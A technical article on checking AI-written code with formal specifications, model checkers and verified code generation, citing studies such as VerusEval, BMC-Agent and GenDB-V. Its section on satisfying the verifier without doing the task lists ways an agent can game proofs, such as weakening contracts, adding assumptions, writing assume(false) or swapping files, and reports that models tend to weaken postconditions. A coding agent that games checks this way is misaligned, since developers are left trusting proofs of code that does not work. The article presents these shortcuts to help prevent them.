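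Loose postconditions often state a necessary condition that is not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor, but it required only that the two were not both even, which allows 3 and 6. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The AI-written contract fixed the length of the result but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the contract.

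Swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" can leave a postcondition that guarantees almost nothing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions have a maximum, meaning that there is an x for which f(x) is at least f(y) for every y. With the order reversed, the theorem states that for every y there is an x for which f(x) is at least f(y), which is trivial because x can be y itself. The same slip could weaken a guarantee against denial of service. "There is a number of steps within which the function handles every file" limits how long an attacker can keep the function busy. If the order is reversed, the guarantee becomes "for every file, there is a number of steps within which the function handles it", which means only that the function eventually stops.

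Other faults come from the conventions of the formal language. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out that a natural number in Lean can be 0, so "positive integer" needs an extra condition. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0. A specification that uses these functions can assign a value to something that does not exist.

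Specifications that reject correct results are often written to compute the answer. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a program had to count the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that built, sorted and merged horizontal intervals. It rejected the correct answer of 13 for five identical circles of radius 2. Claude Opus 4.6's simpler postcondition counted the points column by column and passed every test.

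Finally, a model may copy the specification from faulty code. Given the agent's original header function, it might write the version of φ described earlier, with the wrapping sum, which the function satisfies.

### How often AI-written specifications are faithful

A specification is faithful if it permits exactly the behaviour people intended. According to *LeanSide* (2026), researchers who translate mathematics have measured faithfulness by similarity of meaning, equivalence in both directions, whether the structure of an argument survives, and whether a system preserves errors in the original.

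Cornish and colleagues test whether errors survive translation into a formal language. They alter a valid reasoning step to make it false, and have a system translate both versions. If a prover can prove the translation of the false step, the system has silently corrected it, and if the prover can refute the translation of the valid step, the system has introduced an error. The test needs no reference answer or AI judge, but a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would pass. On 12,784 steps, all four specialised translators made many silent corrections, and those that handled valid steps best made the most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made significantly fewer.

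Agarwal and colleagues tested program specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs. These attempts supplied realistic invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The researchers compiled each specification, written for the Rust verifier Verus, into a runnable program and tested it on an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones per problem.

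Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. If the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so testing with only valid examples overstates performance. GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent, succeeding at least once in three attempts on 75.6% of problems but all three times on only 34.8%. When the researchers asked for ordinary code, it solved 153 of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification, so difficulty with the problems themselves does not explain most of its failures.

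Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 failed the tests, and the model accepted 49 of those, about a quarter. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. A model's approval of a specification is therefore weak evidence, at least when the same model wrote it.

*VerusEval* compares AI-written contracts with reference contracts by proof, which covers every input. If the reference has precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀, and the AI's contract has P and Q, then the two are equivalent if Verus can prove four implications:

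P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q

If the first fails, the AI's precondition may exclude inputs that the reference allows, and if the third fails, its postcondition may allow results that the reference forbids. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the resulting programs with their contracts and proofs, but only 46.8% of the accepted contracts were provably equivalent to the reference. Among contracts that passed every test on sample inputs and outputs, 63.2% were provably equivalent. Completely empty contracts were rare, and the postcondition was always true in about 1.4% of cases.

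The true share of faithful contracts could be higher than 46.8%, because a failed proof does not show that a contract differs from its reference, and because some of the references were wrong. The researchers found probable defects in 36 of the 61 reference contracts they had picked out as suspicious. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. After they added this requirement, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had seemed to differ from the reference were equivalent to it.

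All these tasks started from a correct description or correct code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on written requirements, each paired with a C program that might not meet it. Human contestants wrote the 1,403 programs, and 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program. Each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most other attempts had invalid syntax, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify. In 185 of 2,709 attempts, the wrong program passed verification. The researchers attributed 74 of these passes to weak specifications and 111 to specifications that followed the bug. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had 33 such passes, 27 of them from specifications that followed the bug. The researchers classified specifications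 by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement.

The share of programs that pass verification is a poor target for an AI system. In the same study, models achieved their highest pass rate on correct programs, 22.7%, when they saw only the code. Adding the requirement reduced it to 18.5%, partly because specifications closer to the requirement were harder to prove. A developer who selects for successful proofs will therefore tend to favour specifications copied from the code, which reproduce its bugs. Repeated repair carries a similar risk. On wrong programs, the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 wrote was highest after one round of repair and lower after further rounds.

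*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier task. VeriFast verifies C programs that manage memory through pointers. Three models had to add everything VeriFast needed to verify 303 functions, and 31.4% of their 2,727 outputs passed. The researchers judged 87% of the contracts equivalent to the intended behaviour, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. However, two thirds of the prompts already contained a formal contract, which the models only had to preserve. When the models started from plain language, 71% of their contracts were equivalent, and these prompts produced 114 of the 116 weaker contracts.

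The models in these experiments are weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so current error rates are probably lower. But the finite tests miss some faults, and none of the experiments covered security properties of large systems.

### Testing a specification of the header function

Five tests catch most of these faults. Suppose that an AI system drafts the following specification for the header function, where off and len are the two numbers in the file and all arithmetic uses ordinary whole numbers:

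```
assume:     n and cap are the true sizes of file and out
            n ≥ 8 and off + len ≤ n
guarantee:  the result is 0 or −1
            if the result is 0, then len ≤ cap
```

The first test is to find an input that meets the assumptions, by hand or with an SMT solver. A 16-byte file with off = 8 and len = 8 meets them, so the draft is not vacuous. The second test is to try inputs that the specification should allow, especially hostile ones. The attacker's pair from earlier, off = 2³² − 16 and len = 32, does not meet the assumptions for a small file, because the true sum is far larger than n. Because the draft's assumptions exclude the attack, the agent's original, faulty function satisfies the draft. The condition on off + len therefore has to move from the assumptions to the guarantee.

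Next, feed the specification wrong outputs. For the 16-byte file and an 8-byte buffer, the correct result is 0, with the last eight bytes of the file in the buffer. The draft also accepts a result of 0 with a buffer full of zeros, and a result of −1. *VerusEval* suggests how to choose such cases. In one of its tasks, the researchers removed the assumption N > 0, and no test noticed, because every invalid input also broke another assumption. Each invalid input should therefore break only one assumption, and each wrong output only one guarantee. These tests lead to a stronger specification:

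```
assume:     n and cap are the true sizes of file and out
            file and out do not overlap
guarantee:  the result is 0 if n ≥ 8, off + len ≤ n and len ≤ cap,
            and −1 otherwise
            if the result is 0, out[i] = file[off + i] for every i < len
            no other byte of file or out changes
```

The assumption that the two areas of memory do not overlap is needed because C does not define what memcpy does when they do. Trying to prove the function correct without this assumption would fail, which would reveal that it was missing.

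The third test is to introduce bugs into the program and see whether the proof fails. Starting from the corrected header function, one could delete the call to memcpy, restore the agent's original check, or change `len > n - off` to `len >= n - off`, which wrongly rejects a field that ends at the last byte of the file. All three altered programs satisfy the first draft of the specification but violate the stronger one. A failed proof may only mean that the solver stopped without an answer, so it helps to look for a specific input on which the program violates the specification. The specification should be stored where the agent that writes the code cannot change it, both during this test and afterwards.

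The fourth test is to have another person or model write a second specification without seeing the code or the first version, and then try to prove the two equivalent. Suppose the second version, written in Lean, gives the condition for success as n ≥ 8, len ≤ n − off and len ≤ cap. The proof fails because the two versions disagree about a 1,000-byte file with off = 5,000 and len = 0. The variables are natural numbers, so Lean computes 1,000 − 5,000 as 0 and the second version requires success, while the first requires −1. Somebody has to decide whether an empty field beyond the end of the file is valid. Rejecting it, as the first version does, is better because C does not allow a program even to compute an address that far past the end of an array. Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two models can make the same mistake, as GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini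 3.1 Pro did with the rectangles.

In the last test, a model that has not seen the original request translates the specification back into plain language, and a person compares the result with the threat model. The first draft would come back as something like "if the field lies entirely inside the file and the function reports success, the field is no longer than the buffer". A reader who knows that attackers write the files should object to the first condition. The translating model may silently correct an error in the specification, so the reader should also see a few specific cases that the specification accepts and rejects, such as the attacker's file and the empty field at offset 5,000. None of the five tests would detect differences between the verifier's model of C and the program that actually runs.

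## Searching finished code for counterexamples

The cheapest way to use a specification φ is to look for an input on which finished code violates it. A tool translates the code into a formula that describes its possible runs, adds the negation of φ, and asks a solver whether both can be true at once. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the combination as

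E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

where E(τ) means that the program can perform the run τ, P(τ) means that τ has the required property, and ∧ and ¬ stand for "and" and "not". A solution is a counterexample, or witness, and if there is none, the property holds for every run that E describes. The developer writes no proof and often no loop invariants.

### Solving for the attack

In the agent's original header function, a run reaches the copy only if it passes the checks, so E is

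n ≥ 8 and (off + len) mod 2³² ≤ n and len ≤ cap

The bounds requirement fails, in ordinary whole-number arithmetic, when off + len > n or len > cap. The checks already exclude len > cap, so the solver must find values for which off + len > n but the wrapped sum is at most n.

A common method is to treat each number as a row of bits and the addition as a circuit of logic gates. If the addition carries nothing out of the top bit, the wrapped sum equals the true sum, which cannot be both at most n and greater than n. The top bit must therefore carry, so the true sum is at least 2³². One solution is n = 8, cap = 1, off = 2³² − 1 and len = 1. An eight-byte file containing these values of off and len makes the function copy one byte from about four gigabytes past the start of the file. The developer can confirm the fault by running the program on that file.

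With the corrected check, E becomes n ≥ 8, off ≤ n, len ≤ n − off and len ≤ cap. No values satisfy these conditions and also make off + len > n. The function has no loop of its own, and the tool can treat the copy as a single operation, so this result covers every input and proves the property in the tool's model of C.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker encodes a program as a formula of fixed length, but a loop may run any number of times. The checker therefore replaces each loop with k copies of its body, so a result of "no counterexample found" covers only runs with at most k passes through each loop.

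Suppose a program calls the corrected header function once for each field in a file and appends every field to the same 1,000-byte buffer. It limits each field to 255 bytes but always passes cap = 1,000 instead of the remaining space. Three fields total at most 765 bytes, so a check with k = 3 finds nothing wrong. A fourth field can bring the total to 1,020 bytes and overwrite 20 bytes past the end of the buffer.

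Most tools can add an unwinding assertion, which checks that no run needs more than k passes. If it holds, the bounded result covers every run and is therefore a proof. Here it would fail for any k, because a file may contain any number of fields. A developer could make it hold by adding a precondition that files never contain more than three fields, but this would hide the bug, and an attacker could still send a fourth field.

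Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 such checks in 24 open-source C and Rust projects. The median check took 0.62 seconds, and every project used unwinding assertions. However, 63% of the checks restricted the inputs with preconditions, and 54% set explicit loop bounds, with a median largest bound of two. Only three projects contained loop invariants, which remove the need for a bound.

The study also found mistakes in the specifications of 35 checks. A check in s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, was meant to compare a two-byte result with the right answer:

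```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion passes whenever the upper byte `hi` is not zero, regardless of what the code wrote to `dest`. In the Rust library x86_64, a check split addresses into two cases using the condition "the address differs from A or differs from B". Every address meets that condition, so one case contained no inputs. The researchers ran the 21 checks affected by these two kinds of mistake or a third kind, and all 21 passed.

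### Which counterexamples are real

Tools often check one function at a time to keep the formula small, which produces false alarms. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, give the example of a helper that reads four bytes from an address without checking that four bytes are there. A solver finds an address with fewer than four, but every caller has already checked the length. Their system, BMC-Agent, has a language model propose a precondition, here that four bytes are readable, and then checks that the callers satisfy it.

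Tightening a precondition removes false alarms, but it can hide real bugs just as easily. Adding off + len ≤ n to the precondition of the agent's header function would exclude the attack from the check, as it did in the faulty draft specification. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a new condition only if a solver finds no way for the observed callers to violate it. But if the only observed callers were tests with well-formed files, BMC-Agent would accept this harmful condition. Someone still has to decide, as part of the threat model, whether outsiders can call the function.

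BMC-Agent checked 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI. Its model checker produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which BMC-Agent reduced to 43 reports, and manual review confirmed 21 of these as bugs. The estimated cost was 15 cents per function. On 29 Linux driver tasks with known faults, the same model checker found 10 of the faults by itself and 18 when BMC-Agent directed it. Most of the effort thus goes into choosing what to check and discarding unrealistic counterexamples, and language models help a great deal with both.

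### Broken by Default

Researchers have applied solvers to AI-written code since at least 2023, when *The FormAI Dataset* presented 112,000 small C programs written by GPT-3.5 and labelled by ESBMC, a bounded model checker. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) extended the work to other models. Livshits describes a related system, ESBMC-AI, which passes counterexamples to a language model so that the model can repair the code.

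These labels depend on how well the tool models the language and its libraries. In *Decalage* (2026), 96 of the 123 violations ESBMC reported were inside its own simplified versions of C++ library functions, and the researchers did not count them as defects in the generated code. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), ESBMC could not read 56.5% of 8,918 C++ programs because a common header file conflicted with its library models. That study also limited loops to ten passes and switched off unwinding assertions, so a program labelled a success could still fail on a later pass.

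In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven models to complete 500 security-sensitive programming tasks each and ran the 3,500 results through COBALT, an analyser from their own company. COBALT flagged 55.8% of them. For 1,055 of the flagged results, the SMT solver Z3 produced a witness, which Blain and Noiseux describe as formal proof that the code is exploitable. COBALT flagged the other 900 or so by pattern matching alone.

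The witnesses prove less than this, because COBALT does not translate the whole program into a formula. It first searches the text and syntax of the code for suspicious patterns, such as

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

with no overflow check nearby. It then asks Z3 whether n × 4 can be smaller than n in 32-bit arithmetic, with n free to take any value. Z3 answers yes and gives a value such as n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which the product wraps to 4. It would give the same answer for every program that contains this line, since the formula includes nothing else about the program. If the calling code limits n to 100, the witness is impossible. The formula for the header function, by contrast, contained the function's own checks, and its free variables were numbers that the attacker really controls.

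The 32-bit arithmetic is also wrong for most current computers. On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof` normally gives a 64-bit number, so C computes the product in 64 bits. For the value 2³⁰ + 1, the product is then 4,294,967,300, which does not wrap. In an earlier set of 90 witnesses, 22 were for Python code, where ordinary integers never wrap.

Blain and Noiseux tested seven selected findings by running them, and six produced a fault. Four were memory errors, including a request for too much memory, and the other two were a weak password hash and an SQL injection. These faults are real, but seven hand-picked cases cannot show how many of the 1,055 witnesses correspond to attacks. In their comparison, six established tools together flagged only two of the 90 earlier witnesses. However, some of these tools look for a path from untrusted input to the dangerous operation, so they may have been correct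 not to flag code where no such path existed. The 55.8% is best read as the share of programs that contain a suspicious pattern.

### When an AI system writes the model

Some flaws involve many computers and depend on the order in which messages arrive, so checking one function at a time will not find them. Engineers can instead describe the system in a language such as TLA+ and use a model checker called TLC to explore the possible orders of events. AI systems can now write these descriptions, and the process may expose bugs, as Claude's attempts at full proofs did in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). However, a bug found in the description is a bug in the program only if the two behave alike.

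The SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, and described the result in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Etcd uses a published protocol called Raft to keep the copies consistent. Claude's model compiled and ran, but it reproduced the specification in the Raft paper's appendix and reflected little of Etcd's code.

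SysMoBench tests for this with eleven real systems. The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged only about 46% on conformance, which measures whether a model matches recorded runs of the code, and 41% on whether it satisfies the properties the system should have. Claude Sonnet's model of how ZooKeeper, a coordination service, elects a leader contained two instructive errors:

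- In the code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both. A checker could then report an election with two winners that the real system would never produce.
- When a server receives a message from a later election round, the code first moves the server to that round and then processes the message. The model ignored such messages, so it could not reach states that occur in every election, and any bugs in those states would go unnoticed.

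The scores are for language models working without specialised tools. The agent Specula gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks, but the same team designed both the agent and the benchmark, so results on other systems would be more informative.

### Comparing the model with the program

Running the model and the program on the same inputs can reveal where they differ. Suppose an AI system models the header function with integers that never wrap. The model and the C code agree on ordinary files, but when off = 2³² − 1 and len = 1, the model returns −1 while the C code goes on to copy. The comparison therefore needs extreme values as well as typical ones.

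Searching finished code for counterexamples is particularly useful when the AI system may change the model to make a proof succeed. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into WhyML, a verification language, and gave it up to ten attempts to get each translation through a prover. In a binary search, Claude had trouble translating Python's floating-point numbers, tried real numbers, and then used integers, for which the prover succeeded. In another function, it replaced a loop with recursion. The prover checked only the WhyML version, so it could not distinguish the change to recursion, which may be harmless, from the change to integers, which may not be.

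SysMoBench compares a model with the real system one step at a time. It records the system as it runs and splits the record into triples of a state, an action and the next state. TLC then checks whether the same action in the model can lead from the first state to the second, so a failed check shows which action is wrong. The vote error fails this check because the model never discards the old vote and so cannot produce the next state recorded from ZooKeeper.

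The method can only test steps that the recording contains. In one run, a lock operation in the operating system Asterinas never occurred, so the benchmark could not test the model of it. A model can also pass if it allows steps the real system cannot take. For example, a ZooKeeper model that let a new vote either replace the old one or be added to it would match every recorded step but also allow elections that cannot happen.

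### Flaws with no stated rule

A solver needs a property to negate. General properties such as memory safety can be specified in advance, but a program can also return a wrong answer or give a user too many privileges without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such logic bugs as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules, or invariants, for how it should work.

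The study tested four ways of finding counterexamples with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests for the bugs it suspects. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. Symbolic execution follows paths through the program with unknown inputs and uses a solver to find values that lead down each path. The fourth method was fuzzing with the model's help.

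*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark of 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite and three image or compression libraries. The model received the code from before the fix and succeeded if it submitted an input for which the old and fixed versions gave different results. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which invariant the code violated.

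| Method | Bugs found with the invariant supplied | Bugs found from the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Agentic code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

The model found even the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. Knowing the invariant mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. For code without written invariants, it therefore makes sense to have a model propose some, have a person who knows the program's purpose correct them, and add them to φ. An informal proof that finds no bugs does not guarantee that there are none, because no proof checker has examined it.

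The exact figures should be read with some caution. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug, and the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning. Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the set is small and that newer models remember some of the bugs. Such recall may explain part of the progress in code review without the invariant, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

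The researchers also found new bugs, which memory of old ones cannot explain. One was in a macOS helper program that runs with full administrator rights. According to Antipov, any local user could exploit it to change who owned system files and then take over the machine, and hardware memory protection would not have prevented this. The program broke a simple access-control rule, which a tool that looks only for memory errors would not check.

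Informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. In one error, dating from 2020, the verifier relied on valid pointers never being zero, but also applied this rule to comparisons that examine only 32 bits. A non-zero 64-bit address can have lower 32 bits that are all zero, so the verifier could accept a program that read memory unsafely. A local user could exploit this to gain extra privileges.

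## Generating code together with its proof

Checking finished code means working with whatever structure the code happens to have. An AI system can instead write a program and its proof together, which lets it choose code that is easy to reason about and record why each loop works. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with such a proof to handwritten code. The process is a loop:

1. Somebody fixes the specification φ and stores it where the agent cannot change it.
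2. The agent writes the code, a contract for each helper function and an invariant for each loop.
3. A verifier checks the code against φ and the contracts.
4. If the check fails, the agent receives the error messages, changes the code or its annotations, and submits again.
5. If the check succeeds, the compiler strips out the annotations and compiles exactly the code that the verifier accepted.

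The second step, adding loop invariants and similar annotations, used to deter programmers. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that these annotations require knowledge of logic that most developers lack, and proposes a tool in which a language model adds them.

### The header function with its annotations

Here is the header function in the style of Verus. It returns true where the C version returned 0, and false where that version returned −1.

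```rust
// Specification: the agent cannot edit this part
spec fn fits(f: Seq<u8>, cap: int) -> bool {
    f.len() >= 8 && offset(f) + length(f) <= f.len() && length(f) <= cap
}
spec fn copied(f: Seq<u8>, before: Seq<u8>, after: Seq<u8>, k: int) -> bool {
    after.len() == before.len() && (forall|j: int| 0 <= j < after.len() ==>
        after[j] == (if j < k { f[offset(f) + j] } else { before[j] }))
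}
fn copy_field(file: &Vec<u8>, out: &mut Vec<u8>) -> (ok: bool)
    ensures
        ok == fits(file@, old(out)@.len() as int),
        copied(file@, old(out)@, out@, if ok { length(file@) } else { 0 }),
// The agent writes everything below
{
    if file.len() < 8 { return false; }
    let off = read_u32(file, 0) as usize;
    let len = read_u32(file, 4) as usize;
    if off > file.len() || len > file.len() - off || len > out.len() {
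        return false;
    }
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < len
        invariant
            i <= len,
            off == offset(file@),
            off + len <= file.len(),
            len <= out.len(),
            copied(file@, old(out)@, out@, i as int),
        decreases len - i,
    {
        out.set(i, file[off + i]);
        i = i + 1;
    }
    true
}
```

The `spec` functions exist only for the verifier. Two more, `offset` and `length`, give the two numbers in the header as ordinary whole numbers, and the contract of the helper `read_u32` guarantees that it returns the same numbers. The expression `file@` means the file's contents as a mathematical sequence, and `old(out)` means the buffer before the call. The condition `copied` holds when the first k bytes of the buffer come from the field and the rest are unchanged. When the function fails, k is 0, so the whole buffer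 must be unchanged.

The contract has no precondition because Rust guarantees what the earlier specification assumed, that n and cap were the true sizes and that the two areas of memory did not overlap. A Rust vector stores its own size, and a mutable reference cannot overlap with any other reference.

Verus checks the loop without running it. For an arbitrary pass, it assumes only the invariant and the condition `i < len`, and tries to prove that the invariant still holds afterwards. If the agent leaves out `off + len <= file.len()`, Verus reports that `file[off + i]` may lie outside the file, because it does not carry that fact into the loop from the check above. Once the agent adds the line, `i < len` gives `off + i < off + len`, which is at most the file's length. When the loop ends, `i` equals `len`, and the last line of the invariant becomes the second guarantee. Verus proves that the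 loop ends using the `decreases` line, which gives a quantity that shrinks on each pass.

If the agent added the two numbers as 32-bit values, as it did in C, Verus would reject the addition because the sum might overflow.

### How often the loop succeeds

In 2025 a benchmark called Vericoding tested whether language models could write verified code from formal specifications. According to *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, the models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The languages had different sets of tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to which is easiest. On pure Dafny verification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

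*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) improves the repair step by sorting each Dafny error into one of four kinds and responding differently to each. If an invariant is missing, for example, the model adds one without changing the rest of the program. With GPT-5.5 and at most five rounds, the system verified 91.6% of 178 tasks, most of them at the first attempt. A simpler loop, in which the model reasoned step by step and then tried to fix whatever error came back, verified 77.5%.

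Nearly half of these tasks come from an existing public benchmark, and the others from tutorials and open-source projects, so GPT-5.5 may have seen some of them in training. The system also writes each contract itself from a plain-language description, so the 91.6% measures how many programs meet their contracts, whether or not those contracts match the descriptions.

*VeriBench launch* presents a harder test of 884 Python programs paired with Lean versions, many of them concerned with security. For sample tasks, it explains why a shallow theorem would be inadequate. But most benchmark tasks are single functions, so success on them is weak evidence that an agent can verify a whole system.

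### Satisfying the verifier without doing the task

An agent that needs a successful check may find an easier way to get one than writing correct code. The header function offers several opportunities:

| Shortcut | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the contract | Delete the line that requires the bytes to be copied | Keep the specification in read-only files |
| Add an assumption | Require off + len ≤ n, which excludes the attack | Fix the preconditions as well as the guarantees |
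| Skip the proof | Write `assume(false)`, from which anything follows | Reject commands that accept a statement without proof |
| Verify unused code | Prove one function correct and have the program call another | Fix the function through which the program enters the agent's code |
| Never return | Loop forever, so that no result can violate the contract | Require a proof that every loop ends |
| Always report failure | Return "out of memory" every time, if the contract permits that answer | State exactly when each failure is allowed |
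| Swap the code | Verify one file and compile another | Verify and compile in a single step |

Telling the model not to change the specification is a weaker safeguard than any of these. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to weaken postconditions to make verification trivial, so their code-writing prompt forbids changes to the specification. A later repair step can still add conditions when the system attributes a failure to a gap in the specification. If the description mentions a "non-negative integer", adding `requires x >= 0` is correct, but the same step could also add an assumption that excludes an attack.

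### GenDB-V

*GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2027) presents a system designed around these preventive measures, in which Claude Opus 5.5 writes database engines in Rust and proves them correct with Verus. Databases are a good test because a wrong answer usually looks like a correct one. A bug that caused wrong answers in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, remained for 20 years.

The specification comes from SQLSpec, a library that mathematically defines the meaning of queries in SQL, the standard database language. SQLSpec follows PostgreSQL's documentation and covers missing values, duplicate rows, errors such as division by zero, and queries with several correct results because they leave row order unspecified. A deterministic program translates each SQL query into SQLSpec, so no language model can misread the query or drop a condition. Each element of the query corresponds to one element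 of SQLSpec, which keeps the translator short enough to audit.

Suppose a query counts the sensor readings above some number k. For the readings 5, 5, 9 and 0 and k = 4, the answer must be 3. The agent's code loops over the rows, maintaining the invariant that the running count equals the number of readings above k among the rows so far. The proof covers every valid database and every 64-bit value of k. It also lets the agent use shortcuts that would otherwise be risky. For instance, if the database forbids negative readings and k is below zero, the code can return the number of rows without reading any of them.

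The agent may also design how the engine stores the data. It defines a relation Rep(S, D), which says that the stored bytes S represent the database D. The requirement for a query is then

for every D, S and p: if Valid(D) and Rep(S, D), then Allowed(D, Q(p), E(S, p))

where p stands for the values that the user fills in, such as k, Q(p) is the query in SQLSpec, and E is the agent's code. Rep appears among the assumptions, so an agent that defined it as never true would satisfy the requirement vacuously. GenDB-V prevents this with a second requirement, that storing any valid database D produces an S for which Rep(S, D) holds. A third requirement says that the same S cannot represent two different databases. Without it, the agent could discard every column that the query does not use.

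To avoid wasting effort on proofs, the agent first tries out fast designs without them and then proves only the fastest. An isolated verifier checks the result, with the specification files and the entry function set to read-only. The entry function validates the inputs, calls the agent's code and has the requirement as its postcondition. The verifier rejects unsafe Rust and external libraries, disables every command that skips a proof, and compiles the code in the same pass. The engine may report that a number is too large only if evaluating the query produces such a number.

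Verus proves that queries return permitted results, storage loses no data, the code has no memory errors or silent overflows, parallel threads do not interfere with one another, and every query finishes. The last guarantee assumes that there is enough memory and that the operating system gives each thread a turn.

#### Speed and wrong answers

Lao and Trummer compared the engines with DuckDB, a popular database for data analysis, and Umbra, a faster research system. GenDB-V produced verified code for all 28 query templates in two benchmarks, TPC-H and SEC-EDGAR.

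| Verified code | Speed relative to DuckDB | Speed relative to Umbra |
|---|---|---|
| TPC-H queries, plain storage, after hardening against changes in the data | 5.69 times | 2.22 times |
| TPC-H queries, storage designed by the agent | 51.6 times | 22.0 times |
| SEC-EDGAR queries, storage designed by the agent | 61.3 times | 28.3 times |
| General engine, both benchmarks | 2.21 to 5.02 times | 1.09 to 2.05 times |

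The first three rows compare code written for particular queries with databases that accept any query, so the last row is the fairest comparison. The general engine handles every query that SQLSpec supports, although the agent tuned it for these benchmarks. Specifications, contracts and proofs make up 67% of its 153,000 lines.

The experiments also exposed wrong answers from other systems. Umbra 26.08 returned an empty result for one query where DuckDB and GenDB-V agreed on a non-empty one. One of its operators reported 0 as the minimum or maximum of some groups that did not contain 0, a bug that later versions fix. Bespoke OLAP, in which a language model writes query code and checks it only by testing, gave wrong answers for 16 of the 28 templates. Valid prices overflowed its 32-bit arithmetic, and an order with 70 lines exceeded a built-in limit of 64. Lao and Trummer found most of these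 failures by reading the code and constructing databases that broke its assumptions. One failure needed no special database, as the code returned only 21 of 22 rows with a currency that the tests had not included.

A proof of correct results does not guarantee speed. The agent's first version relied on properties of the original data, such as rows arriving in a certain order, and became very slow in 595 of 750 runs on databases that the agent built to expose such weaknesses. After the agent revised the code and its proofs, none of these runs was very slow, but some extreme values still trigger slow paths. An attacker who can insert rows might therefore be able to delay the service without violating the specification. The specification also does not cover who may run a query or what somebody could learn from how long it takes.

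The guarantee also relies on SQLSpec, the translator, Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Verus, Z3, Rust and their libraries total about two million lines, according to slides from the Topos Institute. Banning unsafe Rust does not remove the need to trust the compiler. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Claude found a compiler flaw that lets a five-line program in safe Rust read memory it has already freed.

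### Interpreters for RISC-V and Python

SQL has detailed documentation, and Lao and Trummer wrote SQLSpec before any agent started work. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent write the specification too. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, a plain-language description of the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design, and asked for an interpreter, a program that imitates the processor. The agent finished within 30 minutes without human help. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which a separate tool generated 2,848 lines of C++.

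Programs in Rocq are pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs and cannot read a file or print text. The agent therefore wrote the processor's behaviour in Rocq and the input and output directly in C++. The proofs cover only the Rocq code, and they hold for the C++ generated from it only if the tool that generates it works correctly.

The JALR instruction jumps to an address computed from a register and saves the return address. Its specification defines the jump target and the register that receives the return address, and it requires memory and all other registers to stay the same. Without the last condition, an interpreter that jumped correctly but corrupted another register would satisfy the specification. The specification computes the target from the state before the instruction, so it also rules out an interpreter that saves the return address first and then jumps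 to the wrong place when the same register supplies the target and receives the return address.

The finished program passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs caused no crash or hang. However, a language model wrote the specification, code, proofs and tests, so a misreading of the requirements could have affected all four.

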